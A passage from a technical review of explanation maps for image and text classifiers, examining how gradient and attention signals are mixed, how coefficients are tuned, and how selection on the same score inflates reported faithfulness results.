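Adding maps reduced infidelity on ResNet18 from 2.69 with two maps to 2.46 with three and 2.43 with five, after which it stopped improving. Mixing different types of method also seemed to help. Three gradient-based methods scored 2.82, three perturbation-based methods scored 2.92, and all six together scored 2.76. However, the combined set had twice as many maps, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of mixing types.

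Optimising for infidelity took 1.3 seconds per image on DeiT. Optimising for sensitivity took 18 seconds, because the software had to recompute every map for each altered image.

### When ensembles of explanations help

Xu, Anguita and colleagues studied when a combination of explanations beats the best single one in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026). They used ten attribution methods to rank image patches for convolutional networks, then merged the rankings with voting rules. In theory, such rules work well if each ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, the errors are independent, and large errors are exponentially less likely than small ones.

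Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues compared each explanation with the consensus of the explanations. They kept only the top few explanations, choosing the smallest number for which the distances from the consensus fitted the assumed noise. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet after masking the 20 highest-ranked patches. The scores appear to be the remaining accuracy, so lower is better.

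| Voting rule | All explanations | Filtered explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 |

A plain average of all the explanations scored 0.37, worse than the best single explanation's 0.34 (lower is better). Combining only a filtered set did better than either. On a second measure, based on how often masking changes the prediction, the filtered ensembles scored between 0.37 and 0.43 on the same model, worse than the best single explanation's 0.34, but they beat it on images of skin lesions.

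Xu and colleagues attribute the fit to the noise model. But filtering also removes weak explanations, which could improve the result for a simpler reason, which Mahlau and Nolde's ablation suggests. Averaging the same filtered explanations would help separate the two effects.

They also compared models trained on separate parts of a dataset with models trained on the same data, and found that independence made no meaningful difference. This seems to contradict the importance of M12. However, training on separate data doesn't remove the attribution methods' own errors, so M12 may have stayed much the same.

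Voting methods add little when there are only two signals. The Borda count is then equivalent to an equal mixture of ranks. The Schulze and Kemeny–Young methods rely on majorities between pairs of patches, and there is always a tie when the two signals rank a pair differently.

### Selecting layers in FocusViT

FocusViT combines attention and gradients and uses validation data to choose which layers contribute. Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, first compute a map for each layer:

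layer map = Σₕ wₕ × max(0, Aₕ × ∂L/∂Aₕ)

Here Aₕ is the attention of head h, and wₕ is a head weight based on the L1 norm of the gradients, as in GMAR. FocusViT then sums the layer maps from layer m to the last layer. It chooses m by testing different starting layers on a validation set and keeping the one with the best insertion or deletion score.

This gives every layer a weight of 0 or 1, with all the zeros at the bottom of the network. A base-size vision transformer has twelve layers, so there are only twelve settings to test. Ali and colleagues present this as an improvement on *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024), which skips the first few layers by a fixed rule. FocusViT has no λ because it multiplies the two signals.

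The printed formula may have a sign error. Ali and colleagues define L as the loss, which falls as the correct class's score rises. A connection that supports the class would then have a negative derivative, so clipping would remove it and keep the connections that count against the class. They also describe the gradients as sensitivity to the class scores, so their software may differentiate those scores instead of the loss. Readers can check this in the published code.

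They tested a base-size vision transformer on five image datasets. These are the results for Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation:

| Dataset | FocusViT | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.035 | 0.032 (LRP) |
| Dogs | 0.034 | 0.023 (LRP) |
| Indoor scenes | 0.050 | 0.046 (rollout) |
| Caltech-101 objects | 0.156 | 0.015 (rollout) |
| Pets | 0.064 | 0.024 (rollout) |

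FocusViT came first on every dataset, but most of the correlations are close to zero. A correlation of 0.05 means the map accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the model's response. The Caltech-101 result is much higher than the others, and Ali and colleagues don't explain why.

They also claim that FocusViT produces sparser maps, because it has the lowest sparseness score among the methods on every dataset. But they define sparseness as how concentrated a map is, so the lowest score would mean that FocusViT's maps are the least concentrated.

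The paper has no ablation, so it doesn't compare the chosen layers with all twelve, the head weights with equal ones, or the product with attention or gradients alone. It also doesn't report which starting layer the validation step chose. The later tests of GMAR suggest that the head weights may contribute little. The published abstract by Ali and colleagues accurately describes the layer selection as "validation-based", which is a good feature because it keeps the choice separate from the final test. The experiments don't show how much the layer selection helps.

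### Learning from human rationales

Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark as important. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from the last layer of BERT, one from CLS to the token and one from the token to CLS in each of twelve heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a probability that the token is important. ExpNet has 417 parameters, and BERT's weights stay fixed.

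The 8,042 hate-speech training texts already had human rationales. For the other two tasks, Mihaila had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mark the important words in 5,971 film-review texts and 2,426 ungrammatical sentences. Human annotators labelled the test sets, although according to an appendix, they verified the language model's choices on part of the film and grammar sets. This could have made them more likely to accept those choices.

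Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third. The scores are token-F1:

| Held-out task | ExpNet | Best of 13 existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Grammar | 0.468 | 0.356 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 |

ExpNet performed best on all three tasks, each time without using labels from the held-out task. It explains about 14 texts per second, compared with 3 for the 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues.

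However, ExpNet can vary how many words it selects, while the other methods must select a fixed number for each task. On the grammar task that number is 15, which covers nearly all of most sentences. Marking every word would score about 0.355, almost the same as most of the existing methods. On film reviews, ExpNet selected about 2.3 times as many words as the annotators. Its advantage over the 2021 method came from higher recall (0.660 against 0.316), while its precision was lower (0.285 against 0.391).

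The random baseline has a similar problem. Mihaila's main results list it at 0.387 on grammar, above every existing method. But random selection can't be expected to beat the 0.355 obtained by marking every word, so its grammar score was probably swapped with its hate speech score of 0.293. If so, only three of the 13 methods beat random selection on hate speech.

AUROC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how many words a method selects. It is the probability that a map ranks a marked word above an unmarked one. ExpNet had the best AUROC on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods were slightly better on grammar and hate speech. So there is evidence that learning improves the ranking of words on only one of the three tasks.

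The ablation shows that extra inputs can make a learned combination worse. On hate speech, using only the attention from each token to CLS scored 0.503, better than the full model's 0.473. Adding BERT's embeddings to the attention features lowered the score on all three tasks, with the grammar score falling from 0.468 to 0.276. A network trained on two tasks can rely on patterns that don't hold for the third.

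### Why human labels can reward the wrong map

Training on rationales fits a method to what people consider important, whether or not the classifier uses it. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate "food" with negative reviews and ignores "horrible". An annotator would still mark "horrible". If "food" correctly scores higher in the gradient signal and "horrible" scores higher in the attention signal, training on the annotator's labels would push λ towards 0. The fused map would then look sensible but hide the classifier's mistake.

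Mihaila trains ExpNet only on texts that BERT classifies correctly, so that it learns from successful reasoning. This doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier in the example could be right about most negative reviews for the wrong reason.

Mihaila defends the use of human labels by arguing that faithfulness tests are weak, because removing words creates unnatural texts, the model can compensate by using other words, and there is no true explanation to check against. Mihaila therefore considers agreement with people a more principled standard when the stakes are high. These criticisms are reasonable, but they don't make agreement with people evidence about the model. High-stakes uses are also where hiding a classifier's mistake would do the most harm. Mihaila's limitations section more carefully describes the results as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns". ExpNet's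 published tests don't measure faithfulness.

### Learning λ directly

None of these works learns a λ that mixes a gradient signal with an attention signal. Decker and colleagues' maps contain no attention signal, FocusViT selects layers, and ExpNet uses no gradients, although Mihaila suggests adding them in future work.

The two-signal formula could do it with little extra computation. To learn one λ for a whole dataset, we would average M11, M22 and M12 over the images first and then apply the formula. Averaging each image's best λ gives a different answer, as this example shows:

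| | M11 | M22 | M12 | Best λ | Error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Image 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Both | 2.05 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The average of the two best values is 0.50, which would give an average error of 0.69. The best single value is 0.25, with an average error of 0.52, because the first image has much larger errors. Choosing λ separately for each image, as the selector in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* does for its own coefficient, would lower the average error to 0.44. Repeating this calculation on new perturbations would show whether adapting λ to each image is worthwhile.

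Learning λ from human labels is also simple. A logistic regression could predict whether annotators marked a token from its normalised gradient score g and attention score a:

probability = σ(b + β₁g + β₂a)

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and training finds b, β₁ and β₂. If neither β₁ nor β₂ is negative, ranking tokens by this probability gives the same order as the convex combination with λ = β₁ / (β₁ + β₂). Weights of 3 and 1, for example, give λ = 0.75. If a weight is negative, no convex combination reproduces the ranking. Fitting an ordinary linear regression to the measured fall in the class score, instead of a logistic regression to the human labels, would train λ for faithfulness.

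## Choosing and reporting on the same score

A coefficient chosen to maximise the insertion score will nearly always score better on insertion than one fixed in advance, even if the resulting map reflects the model no more accurately. A study that tunes the coefficient on one measure and then reports that measure on the same inputs will overstate the benefit. The overstatement is usually small when the study picks one coefficient for a whole dataset, but can be large when it picks one for each input.

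### How large the bias is

Suppose that 11 coefficients (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1) give equally good maps of an image, and that their insertion scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The chance that all 11 scores lie below x, measured in standard deviations from the mean, is Φ(x)¹¹, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With φ for the normal density, the highest score is on average:

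expected maximum = ∫ x × 11 φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁰ dx ≈ 1.59

The winning coefficient therefore scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean without being any better than the others. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Coefficients tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 11 | 1.59 |
| 101 | 2.51 |

Neighbouring coefficients give similar maps, so the noise in their scores is correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the best of 11 scores leads by only 0.50.

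Averaging over images also reduces the bias, but only if it is done before choosing the coefficient. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 per image, a study that averages the scores of 1,000 images and then picks one coefficient gains about 1.59 × 0.05 / √1000, or 0.0025. A study that picks the best coefficient for each image gains about 0.08 per image, and adding images doesn't reduce this.

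Some of the noise is random, because many attribution methods average over random copies of the input. The rest comes from quirks of the measure. For example, blurring most of an image may happen to leave a shape that the model recognises, which will raise the insertion score every time. Testing on new images can show that a coefficient scored best on the tuning images only by luck. Detecting a selector that exploits quirks requires a different measure, because the selector will exploit the quirks of the new images too.

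In practice, the candidates also differ in quality. If real differences and quirks are independent and equally large, half of the improvement in the score is real.

### FAMPE and its choice for each image

The best-documented case is FAMPE, the method introduced in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*. Its coefficient α balances two frequency bands of the image instead of gradients and attention, but the selection problem is the same. Low frequencies carry an object's coarse shape, and high frequencies carry edges and textures. FAMPE makes several perturbed copies of the image by multiplying its frequency spectrum by:

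α × low-frequency mask × noise + (1 − α) × high-frequency mask × noise

The method averages the loss gradient over the copies, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Each pixel's score is the sum, over all steps, of its change multiplied by its average gradient. At α = 0 the copies contain only high frequencies, and at α = 1 only low ones. The main competitor, AttEXplore, works the same way but perturbs all frequencies alike.

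An earlier version of the paper shows how much selecting α can raise the reported score. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues computed the insertion score at 11 values of α for each of 1,000 images, kept each image's highest score, and reported the average of these maxima as FAMPE's score.

| Network | AttEXplore | FAMPE, best single α | FAMPE, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.424 | 0.422 | 0.480 |
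| ResNet-50 | 0.349 | 0.325 | 0.390 |
| VGG-16 | 0.288 | 0.280 | 0.329 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.574 |

On three of the four networks, no single α beat AttEXplore, so the whole reported gain came from choosing the best-scoring α for each image. On MaxViT-T, about half of the gain came from this choice. AttEXplore was run only once per image. Its perturbations are also random, so a fairer comparison would run it 11 times and keep its best score. The earlier version also chose the lowest deletion score for each image separately from the insertion score, so the two scores could come from different maps.

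The version of October 2026 is much more careful. It replaces the maximum with a selector that doesn't see the final score. For each of the 11 values, the selector builds a rough map from 10 gradient evaluations, where a full map takes 200, and scores it with a shortened insertion test. FAMPE then computes one full map with the winning α. The procedure needs no labels, but takes 2.87 times as long as AttEXplore, compared with 1.03 times for a fixed α. These are the average insertion scores over five networks:

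| How α is chosen | Mean insertion |
|---|---|
| One value per network | 0.425 |
| Selector, for each image | 0.460 |
| Highest final score, for each image | 0.486 |

The selector achieves a little over half of the possible gain. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain this gain, since the selector scores rough maps and the result comes from a separate run. Some images seem to get higher insertion scores from particular values of α. But the selector and the final test both use insertion, so the gain could come from quirks of that measure.

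Yavari and colleagues checked this against human-drawn boxes around the objects, using the pointing game and an energy ratio, the share of the map's total score that falls inside the box. Selection raised the insertion score on all five networks. Across the ten localisation comparisons, two per network, it improved three results and worsened one, the energy ratio on Inception-v3. The insertion gain therefore has little support outside the measure that produced it, though this doesn't prove that the gain is spurious, because localisation measures plausibility.

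In the October sweep, no value of α was best for more than 26% of images on any network, which might suggest that different images need different coefficients.

| Network | Best single α, insertion | Best single α, deletion | Largest share of images won by one α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 15% |
| VGG-16 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15% |
| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | 0.1 | 26% |
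| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 15% |

Noise alone would produce a similar spread. If all 11 values were equally good and their noise independent, each would score best on about 9% of images. Picking the best-scoring α for each image would raise the average score by 0.061, the full gap between 0.425 and 0.486, if the noise had a standard deviation of just 0.04. The best α was also nearly unrelated to the amount of fine detail in the image, which would have been the most natural explanation for real differences. Repeating the sweep with new random perturbations would show how often the same α scores best on the same image.

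The last row of the table shows why one measure isn't enough even for a fixed coefficient. On ViT-B/16, α = 0.8 gives the best insertion score but a worse deletion score than α = 0.2 (0.161 versus 0.133).

Yavari and colleagues chose each network's single α on the same 1,000 images used for the main comparison. By the earlier calculation, this adds at most about 0.005 even with noise as large as 0.1 per image, so it matters much less than selecting α for each image. The evidence supports their advice to use the fixed value by default and to treat the selector as an insertion-specific upgrade, which anyone adopting it should check with an independent measure.

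### The tuning images in GradSkip

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* reports identical scores for GradSkip at α = 0.5 in the sweep over α and the main comparison, so tuning and testing may have used the same images. The six matching scores are insertion minus deletion and the rate of sign violations, each measured with three ways of replacing pixels. The same six scores appear in the sweep over GradSkip's threshold for ignoring heads.

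The main test used 5,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set, and the sweeps also used images from that set. Overlapping data is the simpler explanation for the six matching numbers, but two separate samples of 5,000 could also match after rounding. If scores vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.2 and the six numbers vary independently, this would happen about once in 20 attempts. It would happen more often if the numbers rise and fall together, as they probably do.

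Any resulting bias is probably small. With 5,000 images and the same assumed spread, picking the best of the nine combinations tried would add about 0.004 to the score if all were equally good. GradSkip leads MUTEX, its closest competitor, by 0.01 to 0.05 on this test. Buratti and colleagues also tuned the competing methods, which makes the comparison fairer if those searches were equally thorough.

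The tests on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, best address the overlap because GradSkip's settings were chosen on ImageNet, without these images. On ViT-Base, GradSkip's lead over MUTEX was 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 with the three replacements. On the second network, DeiT-Base, it was 0.01, 0.01 and zero. The coefficient therefore works on new data, though with a smaller advantage. The ImageNet results on DeiT-Base are weaker evidence because they may use the same images that were used to choose the settings, and because the DeiT scores show the odd patterns described earlier.

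The published sweeps did not use localisation, and results on it are mixed. GradSkip and MUTEX were practically tied in the pointing game, but GradSkip did much better on overlap with object outlines. None of these extra tests includes α = 0 or α = 1, so they can't show that mixing the two head scores helps outside the original setting.

### Optimising the score directly

An experiment that optimises insertion without restricting the map shows how far this measure can mislead. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) presents EQO, a method that optimises nested masks for each image to maximise the model's class score while keeping between 10% and 90% of the pixels.

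They also measured whether the insertion score depended on the features the model used for the original image. They switched off internal channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the model's confidence had fallen by half. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The last column gives the share of the insertion score that remained, so a high value means the score relies on other features.

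| Method, ResNet50 on ImageNet | Insertion | Deletion | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.43 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.82 |
| EQO with a constraint on activations | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.42 |

EQO had by far the highest insertion score, but its deletion score was worse than Grad-CAM's, and it kept most of its insertion score after the channels behind the original prediction were removed. Starting from an all-black image, the same optimisation could make ResNet50 predict a requested class for 97% of targets, and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, for 99.5%. The constraint in the last row blocks updates that would push internal activations further from their values on the original image. It removed most of the problem, but also most of the gain in insertion.

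Zhang and McMillan optimised the masks against random solid colours and scored them against black, but EQO still had the highest insertion score, so changing the masking did not reveal its problem. The problem did appear in the deletion score, which suggests that a second measure is a stronger safeguard than a second kind of masking.

A single mixing coefficient is much less dangerous than a free mask because it can only move the map along a line between two existing maps, so it can't produce an arbitrary pattern that triggers the class. A method that learned a separate coefficient for every patch would have far more freedom to produce one.

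Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) argue in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if the area under the insertion curve is the right definition of faithfulness, the principled way to build a map is to optimise it directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, masks the rest, and rewards the network if the model's output stays close to its original output. Ra-NEM learns from one set of images and then explains new ones in a single pass, so it doesn't search for the best score on the image it is explaining.

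Møller and colleagues also report good results on measures they did not optimise, including stability under small changes to the input, a measure based on the smallest set of features to delete, and a test of whether the map changes when the model's weights are randomised. These results are a better defence than a high insertion score alone. But a map could pass all three and still rely on features that the model didn't use for the original image, which is the failure EQO showed.

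They also derive that the insertion and deletion areas add up to one when both use the same masking, which would make deletion redundant as a second measure. This holds for their formula because it removes the lowest-ranked features first, so it keeps the same sets of features as insertion. The usual deletion test removes the highest-ranked features first, so the same ranking can score well on insertion and badly on deletion. For example, if a review contains both "horrible" and "awful", adding either word may be enough for a negative prediction, while removing only one may change nothing.

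### A test that adapts the classifier

Insertion and deletion both feed the model damaged inputs unlike those it was trained on, so a measure that avoids this weakness would be a more independent check. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., AAAI 2026) develops such a measure for choosing between attribution methods and setting their parameters.

Cai and colleagues start from ROAR, an older test that retrains the classifier without the highest-ranked features. A large fall in accuracy counts as a sign of a good map. Well-founded methods often score worse than random on ROAR, and Cai and colleagues trace much of this to negative scores. A feature that supports another class more strongly gets a negative score, so it remains when the top-ranked features are removed. It may still contain plenty of information about the object, which the retrained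 classifier then learns to use.

The alternative keeps the highest-ranked features, masks the rest, and retrains only the classifier head, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. A good map should preserve the input that those layers rely on, so accuracy should stay high. A second test removes features in order of absolute score, which should make accuracy fall quickly. The area between the two accuracy curves measures how well the map separates relevant from irrelevant features. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the training rounds, retraining the head is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

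| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients did well on the convolutional network but almost failed on the transformer, which is a good reason to test each signal on the model being explained before mixing it with another.

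The evidence for the test is partly circular. In the small experiments, Cai and colleagues judge it by whether it ranks Integrated Gradients above the simpler gradients, as theory predicts. When the test didn't produce that order on SwinT, they attributed the result to Integrated Gradients and not to the test. Their explanations, saturation and cancelling interactions between features, are plausible, and adding noise restored the performance of Integrated Gradients. But the result shows that the expected order isn't a reliable standard for judging the test. The retrained head might also exploit the shape of the kept region, which could reveal the class.

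The test gives one score to a whole set of maps, so a selector can't maximise it by choosing a mixing coefficient separately for each image. A study could choose coefficients using insertion and then compare the best few with this test.

### A sound test design

A convincing study of a mixing coefficient could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into a tuning set and a test set before trying any coefficient.
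2. Choose the coefficient, or design the selector, on the tuning set. Count every setting that varies in the search. Eleven coefficients with three normalisation schemes make 33 candidates, and the best of 33 equally good ones leads by about 2.1 standard deviations.
3. Fix all the settings and run the test set once.
4. Report the tuned measure alongside at least one that played no part in tuning, named in advance. Otherwise the study can pick the most favourable second measure afterwards.
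5. Repeat the removal tests with another way of masking. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared 11 kinds of masking on 14,000 explanations and found that the ranking of methods under deletion depended heavily on the choice. The ranking under insertion was more stable.
6. Run the same tests on simple controls.

Each control rules out a different explanation for a good result:

| Control | What beating it would show |
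|---|---|
| λ = 0 and λ = 1 | Mixing is better than either signal alone |
| λ = 0.5 | Tuning helped |
| Product of the two signals | The weighted sum is worth its extra setting |
| A random λ for each input | The selector's choices contain useful information |

The random control is particularly useful on the second measure. If a selector beats the random control on insertion but not on any other measure, it has probably learned little more than how to predict insertion scores. Competing methods that depend on random perturbations should get as many attempts per input as the selector.

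The study should compare maps of the same inputs and report a confidence interval for the average difference:

mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences / √n

Pairing matters because some images have high insertion scores under every method. Suppose two coefficients have scores with a standard deviation of 0.25 over 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.9. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives an interval of ±0.022 for the mean difference. The paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.11, which narrows the interval to ±0.007. Only the paired analysis would then distinguish an improvement of 0.015 from zero. With the same standard deviation of paired differences, a study would need about 1,000 test images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01.

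A selector that chooses a coefficient for each input searches for a good score on the test inputs themselves, so separating the data in the first step doesn't protect against quirks of its measure. The insertion score can show that such a selector works as designed, but evidence that its maps are better has to come from the measures it doesn't optimise.

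## When faithfulness, localisation and human judgement disagree

If researchers tune the mixing coefficient λ on one measure and check it against a second, the best value on the second may lie at the opposite end of the range. The best λ therefore depends partly on which measure they use.

### Opposite rankings on foot ulcers

Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, trained a network to outline diabetic foot ulcers in photographs. The network is convolutional with six transformer layers in the middle, so both Grad-CAM and attention rollout can be applied to it. They compared the maps from the two methods on 200 images in which experts had outlined the ulcers by hand.

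| Measure (higher is better) | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's total score inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Highest-scoring pixel inside the wound | 0.959 | 0.866 |
| Overlap of the thresholded map with the wound | 0.011 | 0.053 |
| Insertion score minus deletion score | −0.116 | −0.069 |

Grad-CAM matched the wound better on two of the three localisation measures, while rollout did better on the faithfulness test (p = 0.038). Asare and colleagues call the methods complementary, but they didn't test a mixture.

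We can work out how a mixture would do on the first measure. If neither map has negative scores and each adds up to one, the share inside the wound is:

0.871λ + 0.102(1 − λ)

This is a straight line, so tuning λ on it always selects λ = 1, which is Grad-CAM alone. The faithfulness score of a mixture can't be calculated from the scores of its parts, but if it changed steadily from one part's score to the other's, tuning on it would select λ = 0.

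The faithfulness result is weaker than it looks from its p-value. The effect size was 0.15 standard deviations, so if the differences are normally distributed, rollout would score better on only about 56% of images. Asare and colleagues also tested 50 images first, found p = 0.058, and reached significance after enlarging the sample to 200. Testing twice in this way raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 9%.

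The negative scores are also a concern. If both tests cover the whole image and use the same fill, a random ranking scores zero on average, so both maps did worse than random. Asare and colleagues treat scores closer to zero as more faithful, which would then make a random map ideal. Negative scores would be normal if the tests covered only the top-ranked pixels. Including a random map would have shown whether the two maps did worse than random.

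Retraining the network without its transformer layers left its accuracy practically unchanged, so it is also unclear how much the network relies on the layers that rollout describes. On a standard vision transformer, Nishankar and colleagues found the opposite order using a test that correlates a map's scores with the effects of removing features. Grad-CAM scored 0.013 and rollout scored −0.120, the lowest of 13 methods. The foot-ulcer study shows that two measures can disagree, but it doesn't show that attention is generally the more faithful signal.

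### How removal tests go wrong

*Back to the Baseline* measured how far the network's representations of the altered images in insertion and deletion tests lie from those of normal images. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images still within it. A high insertion score may therefore mostly reflect how quickly a map turns a strange image into a recognisable one.

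The choice of fill for the removed parts also favours particular methods, even for a linear model. *Back to the Baseline* proves that gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are optimal when the fill is zero, while the plain gradient is optimal when the fill adds uniform noise. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero changes f by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ matters more, which matches gradient × input. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature in turn changes f three times as much for x₁ as for x₂, which matches the plain gradient. Both rankings are correct for the change they measure, so a sweep over λ could select different values under the two fills without either being wrong.

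None of the fills tested in *Back to the Baseline* both removed the information and kept the images close to normal ones. The paper proposes generating a fill for each network by optimising an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This improved the trade-off, but because each fill is specific to one network, scores from different networks are harder to compare.

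### Scores that ignore the sign

Insertion and deletion use only the order of the scores, so they don't depend on whether a map presents a word as evidence for or against the class. In the earlier review "good service, horrible food", the fused map ranks the words in the order "horrible", "food", "service", "good" for every λ above 1/3. λ = 0.35 and λ = 0.9 therefore get the same deletion score, although the sign of "good" is correct at 0.9 (−0.33) and wrong at 0.35 (+0.06).

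Liu and colleagues designed the faithfulness violation test to catch sign errors. In their experiments, explanations with correct and incorrect signs scored similarly on four common faithfulness measures. On two models that answer questions about images, raw attention had the wrong sign in about 40% of cases, yet on some removal tests it scored as well as or better than attention multiplied by its gradient.

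They also tested the gradient's sign and size separately. Multiplying attention by the sign alone reduced violations from 28–40% to 16–27% on three datasets. Multiplying by the size alone reduced them to 7–25%, even though the resulting scores are never negative. This is presumably because it moves the top score to a part that supports the prediction. Multiplying by the full gradient reduced violations to the 2–6% mentioned earlier.

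Removing the lowest-ranked patches first gives some information about opposing evidence. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, which keeps negative scores, and tests it on ImageNet by removing patches from either end of the ranking. Compared with AGCAM, a method that combines gradients with attention, BiCAM did slightly worse when the test removed the highest-ranked patches first (0.165 against 0.161, lower is better) but better when it removed the lowest-ranked first (0.548 against 0.530, higher is better). Removing patches from the bottom still uses only their order, so it can't check where a map places zero.

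### Boxes, outlines and annotators

A localisation score measures how well an explanation map matches the object's location, which may differ from what the model used. Scoring against bounding boxes is also too lenient. On three networks, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel always fell inside the object's box, but when Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines, only 51% to 60% of the map's total score lay on the object, compared with the 18% expected from a random map.

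More precise outlines don't solve the underlying problem. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with training that encourages Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The images were brain scans from a dataset in which earlier work had shown that the tumour type can be predicted from pixels outside the tumour.

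| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Localisation and insertion improved, but deletion got worse. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the typical variation between test folds, so faithfulness probably didn't measurably change. For pituitary tumours, both models were more than 94% accurate, but Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. If those models used evidence outside the tumour, choosing λ to raise the localisation score would make the map less faithful.

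Human annotators also disagree with each other, which a single score can hide. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists marked the abnormal regions in five muscle scans. For one scan, between 0% and 84% of the same map fell inside the markings, depending on the radiologist. A coefficient tuned to one annotator's markings could therefore be wrong for another's.

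That study also compared maps from a network that merges two convolutional branches, which is different from mixing gradients with attention. On breast ultrasound images, the merged branch had more of its map inside the lesion than the better single branch (11.4% against 7.5%). The single branch did better on a removal test (0.138 against 0.081), but the merged branch did better when the test also penalised uneven results between classes (0.055 against 0.040).

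### The breast MRI case study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested how much such choices matter for a transformer that classifies breast scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model processes each three-dimensional scan as a series of slices. They compared seven explanation methods on 116 test scans, using four ways of removing patches. Three replace the patch's pixels with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches, so it needs no replacement pixels.

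These are the deletion scores for some of the methods (lower is better). HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradient over positions. Gradient attention rollout applies rollout to gradient-weighted attention.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
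| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, every method scored about the same as a random order. A three-class model that has lost all information gives each class a probability of about 0.33, so the first few black patches had probably destroyed the prediction. The black value was far outside the range of real scans. Attention masking separated the methods much better, and Poolpol and colleagues reasonably prefer it.

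They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the removal strategy, but their deletion scores support a more limited claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places under all four strategies, and the differences between the two methods were well within the margins of error. The removal strategy most clearly affected whether the test could distinguish good maps from random ones. GMAR's deletion score under attention masking also needs checking, because it is 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

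The class being explained mattered more. Rollout and last-layer attention give the same map for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients to keep both positive and negative evidence.

| Method, attention masking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
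| Gradient attention rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient attention rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |

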